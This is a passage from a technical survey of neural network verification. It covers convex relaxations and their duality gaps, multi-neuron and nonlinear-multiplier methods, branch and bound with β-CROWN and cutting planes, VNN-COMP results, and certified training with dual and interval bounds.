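The upper edge of the first triangle, y₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is the average of the first two inequalities. Adding y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ to y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is p*. The gap is therefore zero, compared with 1 for the layer-wise dual and about 0.41 for the quadratic dual. Each inequality involves only one neuron, but both neurons depend on x₂, and raising x₂ loosens the bound on y₁ while tightening the bound on y₂.

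This relaxation does not tighten the bound of −1/2 for the three-neuron network. Each neuron has a single input, so the hull is the triangle again.

The hull over all inputs also gives exact bounds for the maximum of two numbers, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), while the triangle relaxation does not. On [0, 1]², the hull includes the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which bounds the maximum by 1, whereas the triangle relaxation gives 3/2. Mao and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two values at a time.

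Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, if a neuron has n inputs in [−1, 1], weights of 1 and no bias, then setting half the inputs to 1 and half to −1 gives a pre-activation of 0. The triangle allows an activation of up to n/2 there. The hull allows only the true value, 0, because this input is a corner of the box and no mixture of other inputs averages to a corner.

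On its own, though, the hull can be looser than a triangle. It uses only the separate ranges of the inputs, which amounts to using interval arithmetic for z, and a verifier may already have a tighter range. In the deeper example, the margin is t − ReLU(t), where t is the output of the three-neuron network. The hull of the last ReLU over its inputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, each in [0, 1], gives a bound of −2/3, while the triangle gives −1/2 if it uses the range [−1/2, 1] for t. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, warn that leaving out such pre-activation bounds can badly weaken the relaxation, and they keep both kinds of constraint.

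Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a fast backward pass that chooses among the new inequalities for each neuron. In their tests, it did better than solving the triangle relaxation to optimality. But De Palma and colleagues point out that it may be looser than the triangle relaxation in other cases, because it uses only two constraints per neuron at a time.

### A dual with exponentially many multipliers

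In the dual of this relaxation, every inequality has its own non-negative multiplier. There are too many multipliers to store, but weak duality makes the bound valid for any non-negative values, and a multiplier of zero has no effect. A solver can therefore work with a few multipliers and leave the rest at zero.

De Palma and colleagues developed two solvers on this principle. Active Set begins with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improves them by supergradient ascent. Periodically, it computes the point that minimises the current Lagrangian, finds the inequality that this point violates most at each neuron, and adds that inequality's multiplier to the set. Most of their experiments allowed up to seven extra inequalities per neuron.

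Saddle Point avoids storing individual multipliers. It limits their total at each neuron and uses a Frank–Wolfe method, which moves towards a corner of the allowed region at every step. At each corner, a neuron has at most one non-zero multiplier, and the fast search for the most violated inequality identifies it. The Lagrangian depends on the multipliers only through a few sums, so the solver updates only those sums, and its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Setting the limit too low loosens the best bound the solver can reach, but every bound it returns is still valid.

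On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, 600 steps of Active Set gave better average bounds than Gurobi with one extra inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set still gave better bounds in less time than Gurobi when it ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, Active Set had enough memory for only one extra inequality per neuron, and Saddle Point gave clearly better bounds in long runs.

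Tighter bounds speed up verification only if they don't take too long to compute. De Palma and colleagues tested this in a complete verifier that splits hard problems into cases, with a limit of one hour for each of 100 robustness properties. The radii had been chosen so that the triangle relaxation could not prove any of these properties without splitting. On a network with 3,172 ReLUs, the verifier ran out of time on 22% of the properties with a dual solver for the triangle relaxation and on 7% with Active Set. The average time fell from 884 to 422 seconds. With Gurobi and one extra inequality per neuron, the verifier needed about 1,600 cases, compared with 83,000 for the triangle's dual solver, but took longer on average, at 949 seconds. On a deeper network, a verifier with loose bounds that are quick to compute was the fastest, at 57 seconds compared with 227 for Active Set.

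### Groups of neurons

The three-neuron network needs constraints that include more than one activation. Singh and colleagues introduced the first relaxation of this kind, k-ReLU, in 2019. It takes up to k unstable neurons from one layer and a polytope that contains their joint pre-activations. The on/off patterns divide this polytope into at most 2ᵏ pieces. On each piece the activations are linear functions of the pre-activations, so the graph over it is also a polytope, and the relaxation uses the convex hull of these graphs. Because the number of pieces can double with each neuron, k has to be small. PRIMA, a later method by Müller and colleagues, replaces the exact hulls with approximations that are faster to compute.

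The whole gain comes from knowing how the pre-activations depend on each other. If they could take any combination of values in a box, the joint hull would be the product of the separate triangles and the bound would not change. In the three-neuron network they satisfy z₁ = z₃ = −z₂ = x, and the result depends on which pair of neurons one relaxes jointly:

- Neurons 1 and 3 satisfy y₁ = y₃, which gives the exact bound of 0.
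- Neurons 2 and 3 satisfy y₃ − y₂ = x. The margin is then y₁ − x, which is never negative, so this pair also gives 0.
- Neurons 1 and 2 satisfy y₁ − y₂ = x. The third neuron still has its own triangle, and the bound stays at −1/2.

k-ReLU also ignores stable neurons. The network for the maximum of two numbers has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU gives the triangle's bound of 3/2 for any k, as Mao and colleagues point out.

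Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, relax only two or three neurons jointly and give the rest single-neuron bounds. Their method starts with DeepPoly and scores each unstable neuron by how wide the output range would remain if that neuron's on/off state were known. It chooses the layer with the highest total score and takes the highest-scoring neurons from it. For these neurons, it looks for constraints of the form

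Σ εₖ(yₖ − gₖzₖ) ≤ d,

where gₖ is a slope from the neuron's linear bounds and each εₖ is −1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them non-zero. Two neurons give 4 such combinations of signs, three give 20 and four would give 72. To find a valid d, the method computes a bound for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the ranges throughout the network.

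They added the method to the verifier Marabou, which then splits the problem into cases, and ran it on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks. The table shows how many queries the verifier settled, as robust or not robust, within 14,100 seconds (nearly four hours).

| Activations in the network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Two or three neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons in groups |
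|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Relaxing nearly all neurons in groups usually took too long, but on the network with bilinear and softmax layers it settled every query, while the partial method failed to settle seven. Shmuel and Katz themselves wrote the version that relaxes nearly all neurons, so its poor overall result does not show how k-ReLU or PRIMA would perform on these networks.

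### Nonlinear multipliers and larger subproblems

One can also change the dual directly. An ordinary multiplier adds μ·(z − Wx − b) to the Lagrangian. In 2021, Berrada and colleagues replaced this with

λ(z) − λ(Wx + b),

where λ can be any function of the layer's variables. They wanted to verify statements about probabilities, for example in networks with random weights, but the idea applies equally to ordinary networks. The difference is zero in every real run, so weak duality still holds.

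For the three-neuron network, the multiplier λ(z) = ReLU(z₃) − ReLU(z₁) closes the gap. Adding λ(z) to the margin leaves only ReLU(z₂), and the other term, λ(x, −x, x), is zero because the first and third neurons have the same input. The minimum of the Lagrangian is therefore 0. Ordinary multipliers only require the mixtures on the two sides of an equation to have the same average, whereas allowing λ to be any function requires them to have the same distribution.

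Berrada and colleagues prove that the best functions λ always give the exact minimum. One such choice sets λ at each layer to minus the margin that the rest of the network would produce from there. All the terms then cancel except the true margin as a function of the input, so minimising it is the original problem. In practice, one has to restrict λ to functions for which the inner minimum, or at least a lower bound on it, is feasible to compute.

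In 2022, Jordan and colleagues kept linear multipliers but enlarged the subproblems. They took the Lagrangian decomposition of Bunel and colleagues and replaced its box of pre-activations with a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map and so retains some of the dependence between neurons. For the three-neuron network, the zonotope is the segment of points (x, −x, x), which gives the exact bound. In general, each subproblem amounts to verifying a two-layer network, which is hard, so they use a lower bound on its optimal value that takes less computation. They reported better bounds in less time than earlier linear-programming and Lagrangian methods.

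### The exact hull of every layer still leaves a gap

Suppose a verifier could compute the exact joint hull of every layer, at whatever cost. Mao and colleagues show that a network with two hidden layers can still have a gap. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the first layer

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

A second layer of four ReLUs computes the margin |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

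If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the margin, 2 − (u₁ + u₂), is at least 1. If either is zero, its term already contributes 1. The input (−1, 0) gives u = (1/2, 1/2) and a margin of exactly 1, so p* = 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). The hull of the first layer's outputs therefore contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the margin is 0, although no input produces it. Constraints on the second layer cannot exclude the midpoint, because they must allow every point in the relaxation of the first layer. The bound is exactly 0, since the margin is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights and cannot be negative. The gap is therefore 1, and the input cannot be certified even though it is robust.

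Both members of the mixture are real runs of the first layer, so the values of its neurons are consistent with each other. But the relaxation passes only their average to the second layer, as if it were a single input. Linear multipliers between the layers have the same weakness, so solving the subproblems of Jordan and colleagues exactly would not close this gap. A nonlinear multiplier on u can distinguish an equal mixture of (2, 0) and (0, 2) from the point (1, 1).

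Mao and colleagues use a similar network to prove that the error can reach any threshold T, for any polytope of inputs. It maps the inputs to a number x in [−1, 1] and computes u = (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)). As x increases, u moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The margin is

2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|.

It is at least T on this path but 0 at (1, 1/2), the midpoint between the ends.

The true minimum p* is T and the bound is 0, so the gap always equals p* and grows only through rescaling. Mao and colleagues therefore also divide the width of the relaxed output range by the width of the true range, which gives a ratio that rescaling does not change. They prove that this ratio can also be arbitrarily large for ReLU networks.

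Their proof approximates a product of u₁ and another term by a ReLU network, but a simpler function shows the same effect. For x in [−1, 1], let u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(1 − x) and

g = u₁ − ReLU(1 − u₂).

If x ≥ 0, then 1 − u₂ = x and g = x − x = 0. If x < 0, then u₁ = 0 and u₂ > 1, so g is also 0. But averaging the runs at x = 1 and x = −1 gives u = (1/2, 1), where g = 1/2. If the margin is 1 − Kg for some K > 0, the true minimum is 1 for every K, while the relaxation's bound is 1 − K/2. The gap can therefore be any positive multiple of p*. However, a large K requires large weights on terms that cancel exactly in every real run, and the theorem does not show that training produces such networks.

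The theorem of Mao and colleagues applies to relaxations that pass information from one layer, or one block of layers, to the next only through a convex set of values. They call their result a universal convex barrier and write that it essentially rules out complete verifiers based solely on convex relaxation. That claim is too broad, because the completely positive formulation of Brown and colleagues is convex and has no gap, though it is intractable.

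### Several layers and other activations

A relaxation that takes the joint hull of all layers at once is exact by definition. Mao and colleagues prove that taking the hull of any fixed number of consecutive layers, such as 10, or any fixed fraction of a network's layers below 100%, such as 90%, is inexact for some networks, and that the error can again exceed any T.

They insert layers between the two halves of the network that pass u on unchanged. With enough of these, no block of consecutive layers relaxed together includes both halves, and the second half again receives only a point from the hull of u. The example on [−1, 1]² has five layers if linear maps and activations are counted separately. When it is padded to 60, even hulls of 54 consecutive layers fail. A program could remove such padding before verification, so this result is less worrying in practice than the two-layer example,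 which has no redundant layers.

The result for single layers extends to every continuous activation that is not a polynomial, because networks with such activations can approximate the ReLU construction as closely as needed. For blocks of several layers, the proof needs a substitute for the layers that leave u unchanged. Mao and colleagues require that the activation never take the same value twice and that, for some pair of inputs, its value at their midpoint equal the average of its values at the two inputs. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent meet both conditions, the second with any pair −c and c. An added layer then maps the midpoint of two real runs to the midpoint of their outputs, so the false point remains after any number of added layers.

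### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also show that adding neurons to a network can remove the gap. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of the output y over the input set. They append two ReLUs that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M).

This leaves every value between m and M unchanged, so the network gives the same output on every allowed input. Since y − m is at least y − M and the slope of a ReLU is at most 1, the difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and M − m. These limits are linear, so they also hold in the joint hull. The relaxed output therefore stays between m and M, however loose the relaxation of the original network is. In the example on [−1, 1]², m = 1 and M = 2, and the bound rises from 0 to 1.

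It follows that every continuous piecewise linear function on a given polytope can be represented by some ReLU network for which the hulls of single layers are exact. This does not help with certification, because building the extra neurons requires knowing m, the value the certifier is trying to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical for this reason.

They also present the result as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, citing the theorem about the maximum of two numbers. But the added neurons work only for the input set that supplied m and M, and for one fixed set, two ReLUs in sequence are enough even for interval arithmetic:

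m + ReLU(M − m − ReLU(M − y)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the output is at most M, and the outer ReLU keeps it at or above m. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is better evidence of an advantage, because the hull over both inputs gives exact bounds on every box without anyone having to know those bounds beforehand.

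## Splitting the problem to close the gap

A relaxation that has a gap over the whole perturbation set may be exact on each half of it. For the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the layer-wise dual gives −1/2, while the true minimum is 0. Splitting the interval at x = 0 closes this gap. On [0, 1], the first and third neurons are always on and the second is always off, so f(x) = x − x = 0. On [−1, 0], only the second neuron is on, so f(x) = −x. No neuron is unstable in either half, so the bound is 0 in both. If 1/4 is added to the output, no choice of multipliers can certify the input over the whole interval, but the bounds on the two halves together certify it.

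### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with the original problem. It takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin there. If the bound is positive, it discards the case. Otherwise it evaluates the real network at one or more inputs from the case. Any input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample and ends the search. If the verifier finds none, it splits the case in two and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the original input is robust.

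For ReLU networks, the usual split fixes one unstable neuron as on (z ≥ 0) in one case and off (z ≤ 0) in the other, which makes it linear in both. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the case is a linear program (for a box of inputs), which has no duality gap. Given enough time, the search therefore finds the right answer, however loose the dual bound is at the start. If time runs out, the smallest bound among the open cases is still a valid lower bound on p*, because every bound for a case also holds for the cases it is split into.

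The network with two inputs has the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its bound before any split is −0.5. Fixing the first neuron gives:

- off: the relaxed margin is 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, with minimum 0.5
- on: the relaxed margin is 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, with minimum −0.5.

The overall bound is the smaller of the two, so this split has not yet tightened it. Splitting the "on" case by the state of the second neuron gives 2.5 − 2x₁ if both neurons are on and 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ if only the first is. Both have a minimum of 0.5. All three remaining cases now have a bound of 0.5, which equals p*.

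A verifier can also halve the range of an input. This works well if there are only a few inputs, but halving the range of one pixel in an image changes very little. De Palma and colleagues note that splitting on activations works better for convolutional networks with about a thousand neurons.

### A split as one more multiplier

A linear-programming solver can take a condition such as z ≥ 0 as an extra constraint. A backward pass is much faster, but its basic form cannot enforce the condition. It can replace the fixed neuron with the identity or with zero, but it still minimises over all inputs, including those that violate the condition.

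*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) solves this by giving each split its own multiplier β ≥ 0. It adds −βz to the Lagrangian if the neuron is on and +βz if it is off. The added term is never positive for inputs in that case, so the minimum of the Lagrangian remains a lower bound there for every β ≥ 0. In the backward pass, a neuron fixed as on gets μ = λ + β instead of λ, and one fixed as off gets μ = −β instead of 0. Everything else stays the same, and β = 0 gives the ordinary pass.

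When the first and third neurons of the three-neuron network are off and the second is on, the margin is −x. Its minimum over [−1, 1] is −1, at x = 1, but this input is in the other half of the third neuron's split. A multiplier β on that split changes the objective to −x + βx, and β = 1 raises the bound to 0.

The multipliers also let the verifier rule out combinations of splits that no input can produce. Suppose a network contains ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). A case with the first off and the second on would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2. With the same β on both splits, the added terms are βx − β(x − 1/2) = β/2, which grows without limit as β increases, so the bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier discards the case. Without these multipliers, a search based on backward passes could fix every neuron and still fail to rule out an impossible case, so it would not be complete.

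Wang and colleagues show that, if the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the split conditions. (That program does not use a stable neuron's range, so its value can be below d*.) Their method can also give a tighter bound than that program by recomputing the pre-activation bounds with a separate set of multipliers. The joint optimisation is not convex, so it may not find the tightest bound, but every setting of the multipliers gives a valid one.

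Speed matters because the search needs many bounds. One comparison used 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. An older verifier that solved a linear program for every case examined about 1,000 cases per property on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases and took two minutes per property on average, and it ran out of time on 3%.

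Wang and colleagues also stopped the search early and counted the images certified by then. The table gives percentages of 1,000 images for the first two networks and of 200 for the third. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons jointly, does not split the problem.

| Network | One backward pass | PRIMA | β-CROWN | PGD: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
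| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

On the first network, splitting left only 0.5% of the images undecided and took an average of seven seconds per image. On the third, it left 18.5% undecided.

### Choosing the neuron to split

The order in which a verifier splits neurons can greatly change the size of the search. Testing every unstable neuron to find the best split would require computing two bounds per neuron at every step. A network may have thousands of these neurons, so verifiers instead estimate how much each split would tighten the bound.

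A widely used rule called BaBSR takes its estimates from the dual. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that the dual objective contains a separate term for each neuron, which the verifier has already computed when it chooses a split. In the backward pass described earlier, an unstable neuron with λ > 0 lowers the bound by λ|l|u/(u − l). In the three-neuron network this penalty is 1/2 for the third neuron and zero for the other two, and splitting on the third neuron does close the gap.

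Splitting on the first neuron improves the bound only if the verifier also updates the other neurons' ranges. Otherwise the third neuron keeps its chord over [−1, 1], and the bad point x = 0 belongs to both cases, so both bounds stay at −1/2. If the verifier recomputes the ranges, any of the three splits works, because each one determines the sign of x. But recomputing the ranges in every case takes a lot of computation in a deep network.

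Splitting on a neuron with a large penalty may not improve the bound much. Each neuron in the network with two inputs has a penalty of 1, yet splitting on either one alone leaves the overall bound at −0.5. De Palma and colleagues therefore use the quickly computed scores only to pick a few candidates. They then compute a fast dual bound for both parts of each candidate split and choose the best split. With this rule, called filtered smart branching, β-CROWN needed an average of 41 cases for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 205 under BaBSR.

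### How many cases the gap costs

Splitting on k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no branching rule is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network. The actual growth depends largely on how the root gap, which is the gap before any split, compares with the true margin.

A network that applies a separate copy of the three-neuron network to each of 20 inputs, then adds the results and a constant m, has true minimum p* = m. Each copy contributes 1/2 to the gap, so the root gap is 10 and the first bound is m − 10. Splitting on a copy removes its contribution to the gap in both subproblems. After splitting on s copies, the bound is m − (20 − s)/2, and the verifier can discard the subproblem once this is positive.

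| True minimum p* | Splits needed in every case | Cases at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 7.25 | 6 | 64 |
| 5.25 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

All five inputs are robust and have the same root gap. A modest improvement in the relaxation can greatly reduce the number of cases. At p* = 4.75, the search ends with 2,048 cases, but it would end with four if a tighter relaxation halved each copy's share of the gap.

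The copies in the example do not interact, so a verifier that bounded each one separately would need only 40 cases in total, fewer than the worst-case count. In trained networks, fixing one neuron may stabilise others, which keeps the number of cases below 2ᵏ.

### Smooth activations

Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations are still curved after the sign of z is fixed. A verifier can split the range of z at any point to get a tighter hull over each part, but no split makes the activation linear. Halving the range cuts the bound on the activation's distance from the hull, Mw²/8, to a quarter of its value, so no finite number of splits brings it to zero.

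Suppose a network with activation z² has margin m + x² − x² on [−1, 1], where a separate neuron computes each square. The true minimum is m. The relaxation keeps the first square and replaces the second with a chord. On a piece of width w, the chord lies up to w²/4 above the curve, so the bound is m − w²/4. Before any splitting, w = 2 and the gap is 1. If the verifier repeatedly halves every piece, it needs 16 pieces to prove the margin positive when m = 0.01 and 128 when m = 0.0001. The bound stays below m for any finite number of pieces.

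A certificate only requires the gap to be smaller than p*, however. If p* is positive, finitely many splits achieve this, as long as they shrink every range that contributes to the gap. If p* is negative, the search finds a counterexample once the pieces are small enough, because the margin is continuous and the verifier tests a real input in each piece. The search can go on forever only if p* = 0. A ReLU search would settle even that case, at least in exact arithmetic, because it ends in linear programs that have no gap.

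Some kinds of split may not close the gap, even when repeated. Fukuda and colleagues verify that a network gives similar outputs on any two nearby inputs. They split on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs. Knowing the sign tightens the relaxation, but the difference between the neuron's outputs is still not a linear function of the difference between its inputs, so their method remains incomplete.

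### Cuts from cases already settled

A certified case can also help with the cases that are still open. In the mixed-integer program, each neuron i has an on/off variable aᵢ. Suppose the search on the network with two inputs has certified the case in which both neurons are on. For all remaining inputs, at most one neuron is on, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Adding the mixed-integer constraints y₁ ≤ 2a₁ and y₂ ≤ 2a₂ gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2(a₁ + a₂) ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 for these inputs. The proof therefore needs only one certified case and this added inequality on a₁ and a₂, whereas plain splitting needed three cases.

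Such an inequality is a cutting plane, or cut. If a certified case had the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off, the cut is

Σ over P of aᵢ + Σ over N of (1 − aᵢ) ≤ |P| + |N| − 1.

A cut inferred from a case in the search is strongest when that case fixed only a few neurons. BICCOS, a method from 2024, infers such cuts. The earlier GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and gives each its own non-negative multiplier in the backward pass, so the result is still a dual bound.

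### Tighter relaxations need fewer pieces

Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by how many convex pieces the input set must be split into for the bounds to be exact. They prove that this number, the partition complexity, is strictly lower for joint relaxations of a layer than for single-neuron ones. In the three-neuron network, the triangle relaxation needs two pieces and the joint hull needs one.

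A network with two hidden layers and margin |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| has a true minimum margin of 1 on [−1, 1]², but the joint hull of each layer gives a bound of only 0. That bound comes from averaging two runs of the network, and cutting the square along x₂ = 0 puts them in separate pieces. In the upper half, the hull of the first layer's outputs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 2). The lowest margin there is 2/3, at u = (1/3, 1), and the lower half is its mirror image. One split therefore raises the bound from 0 to 2/3, which certifies the input. The same split gives a bound of 1/2 with single-neuron triangle relaxations. If the margin were 0.6 lower, the joint hull would still certify the input after this split, but the single-neuron relaxations would not.

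Tighter bounds leave fewer pieces to check, but each bound takes longer to compute, so they do not always save time. De Palma and colleagues therefore start with looser bounds and switch to tighter ones during the search.

### How far complete verification reaches

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on shared problems every year, on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams took part, and there were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition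 (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines β-CROWN with the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS and with GenBaB, which extends splitting to other nonlinear functions. It solved 3,164 instances, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again ran linear bound propagation on graphics cards inside branch and bound.

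One entrant, SuperSimple, does no splitting, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then a backward pass with optimised slopes, and stops if neither settles the instance. The table compares the two on four benchmarks. The time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Time limit | Proofs without splitting (SuperSimple) | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Left undecided by α,β-CROWN |
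|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 116 s | 54 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 30 s | 21 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 0 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified training | 360 s | 0 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The zero for CIFAR-100 is partly by design, because the team that proposed this benchmark removed the images that a plain backward pass could certify. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons and five inputs. Some ACAS Xu instances originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each.

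The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The CIFAR-100 networks have up to 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 80% of their instances. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of its 18 instances allow only a single pixel to change. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes instances harder by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. The overall share of 94% also reflects how people chose the instances, so it does not estimate how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary image and network.

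The certified-training benchmark comes closest to such an estimate, because its proposers first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. Most of these timeouts were on two CIFAR-10 networks tested at a radius of 2/255. For the standard network, the verifier certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so even with about a quarter of an hour per image, the search could not establish which network is more robust.

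## Training networks that have small gaps

A tighter relaxation or a longer search can certify more inputs for a given network. Changing the weights during training can have the same effect, because two networks with identical predictions may have very different duality gaps. Take the three-neuron network with 1/4 added to its output, and give its first and third neurons the output weights a and −a instead of 1 and −1:

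margin = a·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − a·ReLU(x) + 1/4, for x in [−1, 1].

The terms containing a cancel out at every input, so the true minimum is p* = 1/4 for every a. The layer-wise dual gives d* = 1/4 − a/2, which is −1/4 at the original weight a = 1 and positive for any a below 1/2. Training on the dual bound lowers a, but training against attacks leaves it unchanged because no margin depends on it.

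### Minimising the loss at the dual bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, designed their single backward pass for this kind of training. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the margin over rival class j. Wong and Kolter replace each margin with its dual bound gⱼ over the perturbation set:

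loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ)).

Since gⱼ never exceeds the true minimum margin, this loss is an upper bound on the loss any allowed perturbation could cause. Gradient descent can minimise it directly, because automatic differentiation applies to the whole calculation of gⱼ, including the pre-activation bounds.

With one rival, the gradient of the loss is −∇g/(1 + eᵍ). The bound g equals p* minus the duality gap and the solver's shortfall, so a small increase in p* lowers the loss exactly as much as an equal decrease in the gap. In the example, two steps of gradient descent on the loss at d*, with step size 1, lower a from 1 to 0.72 and then to 0.46. The bound rises from −0.25 to 0.02, which certifies the input, although the network's output has not changed anywhere. (Wong and Kolter's pass, with its fixed slopes, gives a bound 1/2 lower, but its gradient in a is the same.)

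In a larger network, the backward pass subtracts λ|l|u/(u − l) from the bound for every unstable ReLU with λ > 0. Training can reduce this penalty by narrowing the neuron's range or moving its midpoint away from zero, and the penalty is zero once the neuron is stable. The bound also contains the term −ε‖W₁ᵀμ₁‖₁, which favours small and sparse weights.

Wong and Kolter observed these effects in a convolutional MNIST network trained at radius 0.1. Few neurons in any layer were unstable, and in the last hidden layer about 90% were always off. Many of the convolutional filters were sparse and some contained only zeros. The table gives error rates in percent for this network and two others, one of which recognises human activities from sensor data.

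| Data and radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Dual bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95 | 63.82 | 81.56 |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Dual bound | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |

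After training on the dual bound, the attack and the certificate differ on at most 3% of the images or recordings. However, clean error rises, more than doubling on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, mainly because the method must also compute dual bounds for the hidden neurons.

### Training with interval bounds

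Interval arithmetic takes much less computation. If the inputs of a layer have half-widths r, its pre-activations have half-widths |W|r, so bounding the whole network takes about as much work as running it twice. Wong and Kolter found that, for one output of a random network with four hidden layers, interval arithmetic gave bounds of −11.68 and 13.47, while the true range was 1.81 to 1.85. They concluded that such bounds were of no particular use for robust classification.

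That conclusion holds for networks with fixed weights, but training on interval bounds changes the weights until the bounds become useful. In the three-neuron example, the interval bound is 1/4 − a. It falls twice as fast as d* when a increases, so training on it reduces a more strongly. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers this way in 2018 and called the method interval bound propagation (IBP). The method needed a careful start, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). It raised the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the loss at the bound. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with a special initialisation and regularisation.

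Interval bounds are exact only for a very restricted class of networks. For two consecutive linear layers with input half-widths r, the true output half-widths are |W₂W₁|r, while interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|r. If no weight is zero, the two agree only when all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. With ten inputs, ten hidden neurons, ten outputs and random weight signs, the probability that they agree is about 3 × 10⁻⁵². *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* derives exactness conditions for deeper linear networks and shows that they strongly constrain the weights. It offers this as an explanation for why interval-trained networks lose accuracy.

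### Mixing attacks and bounds

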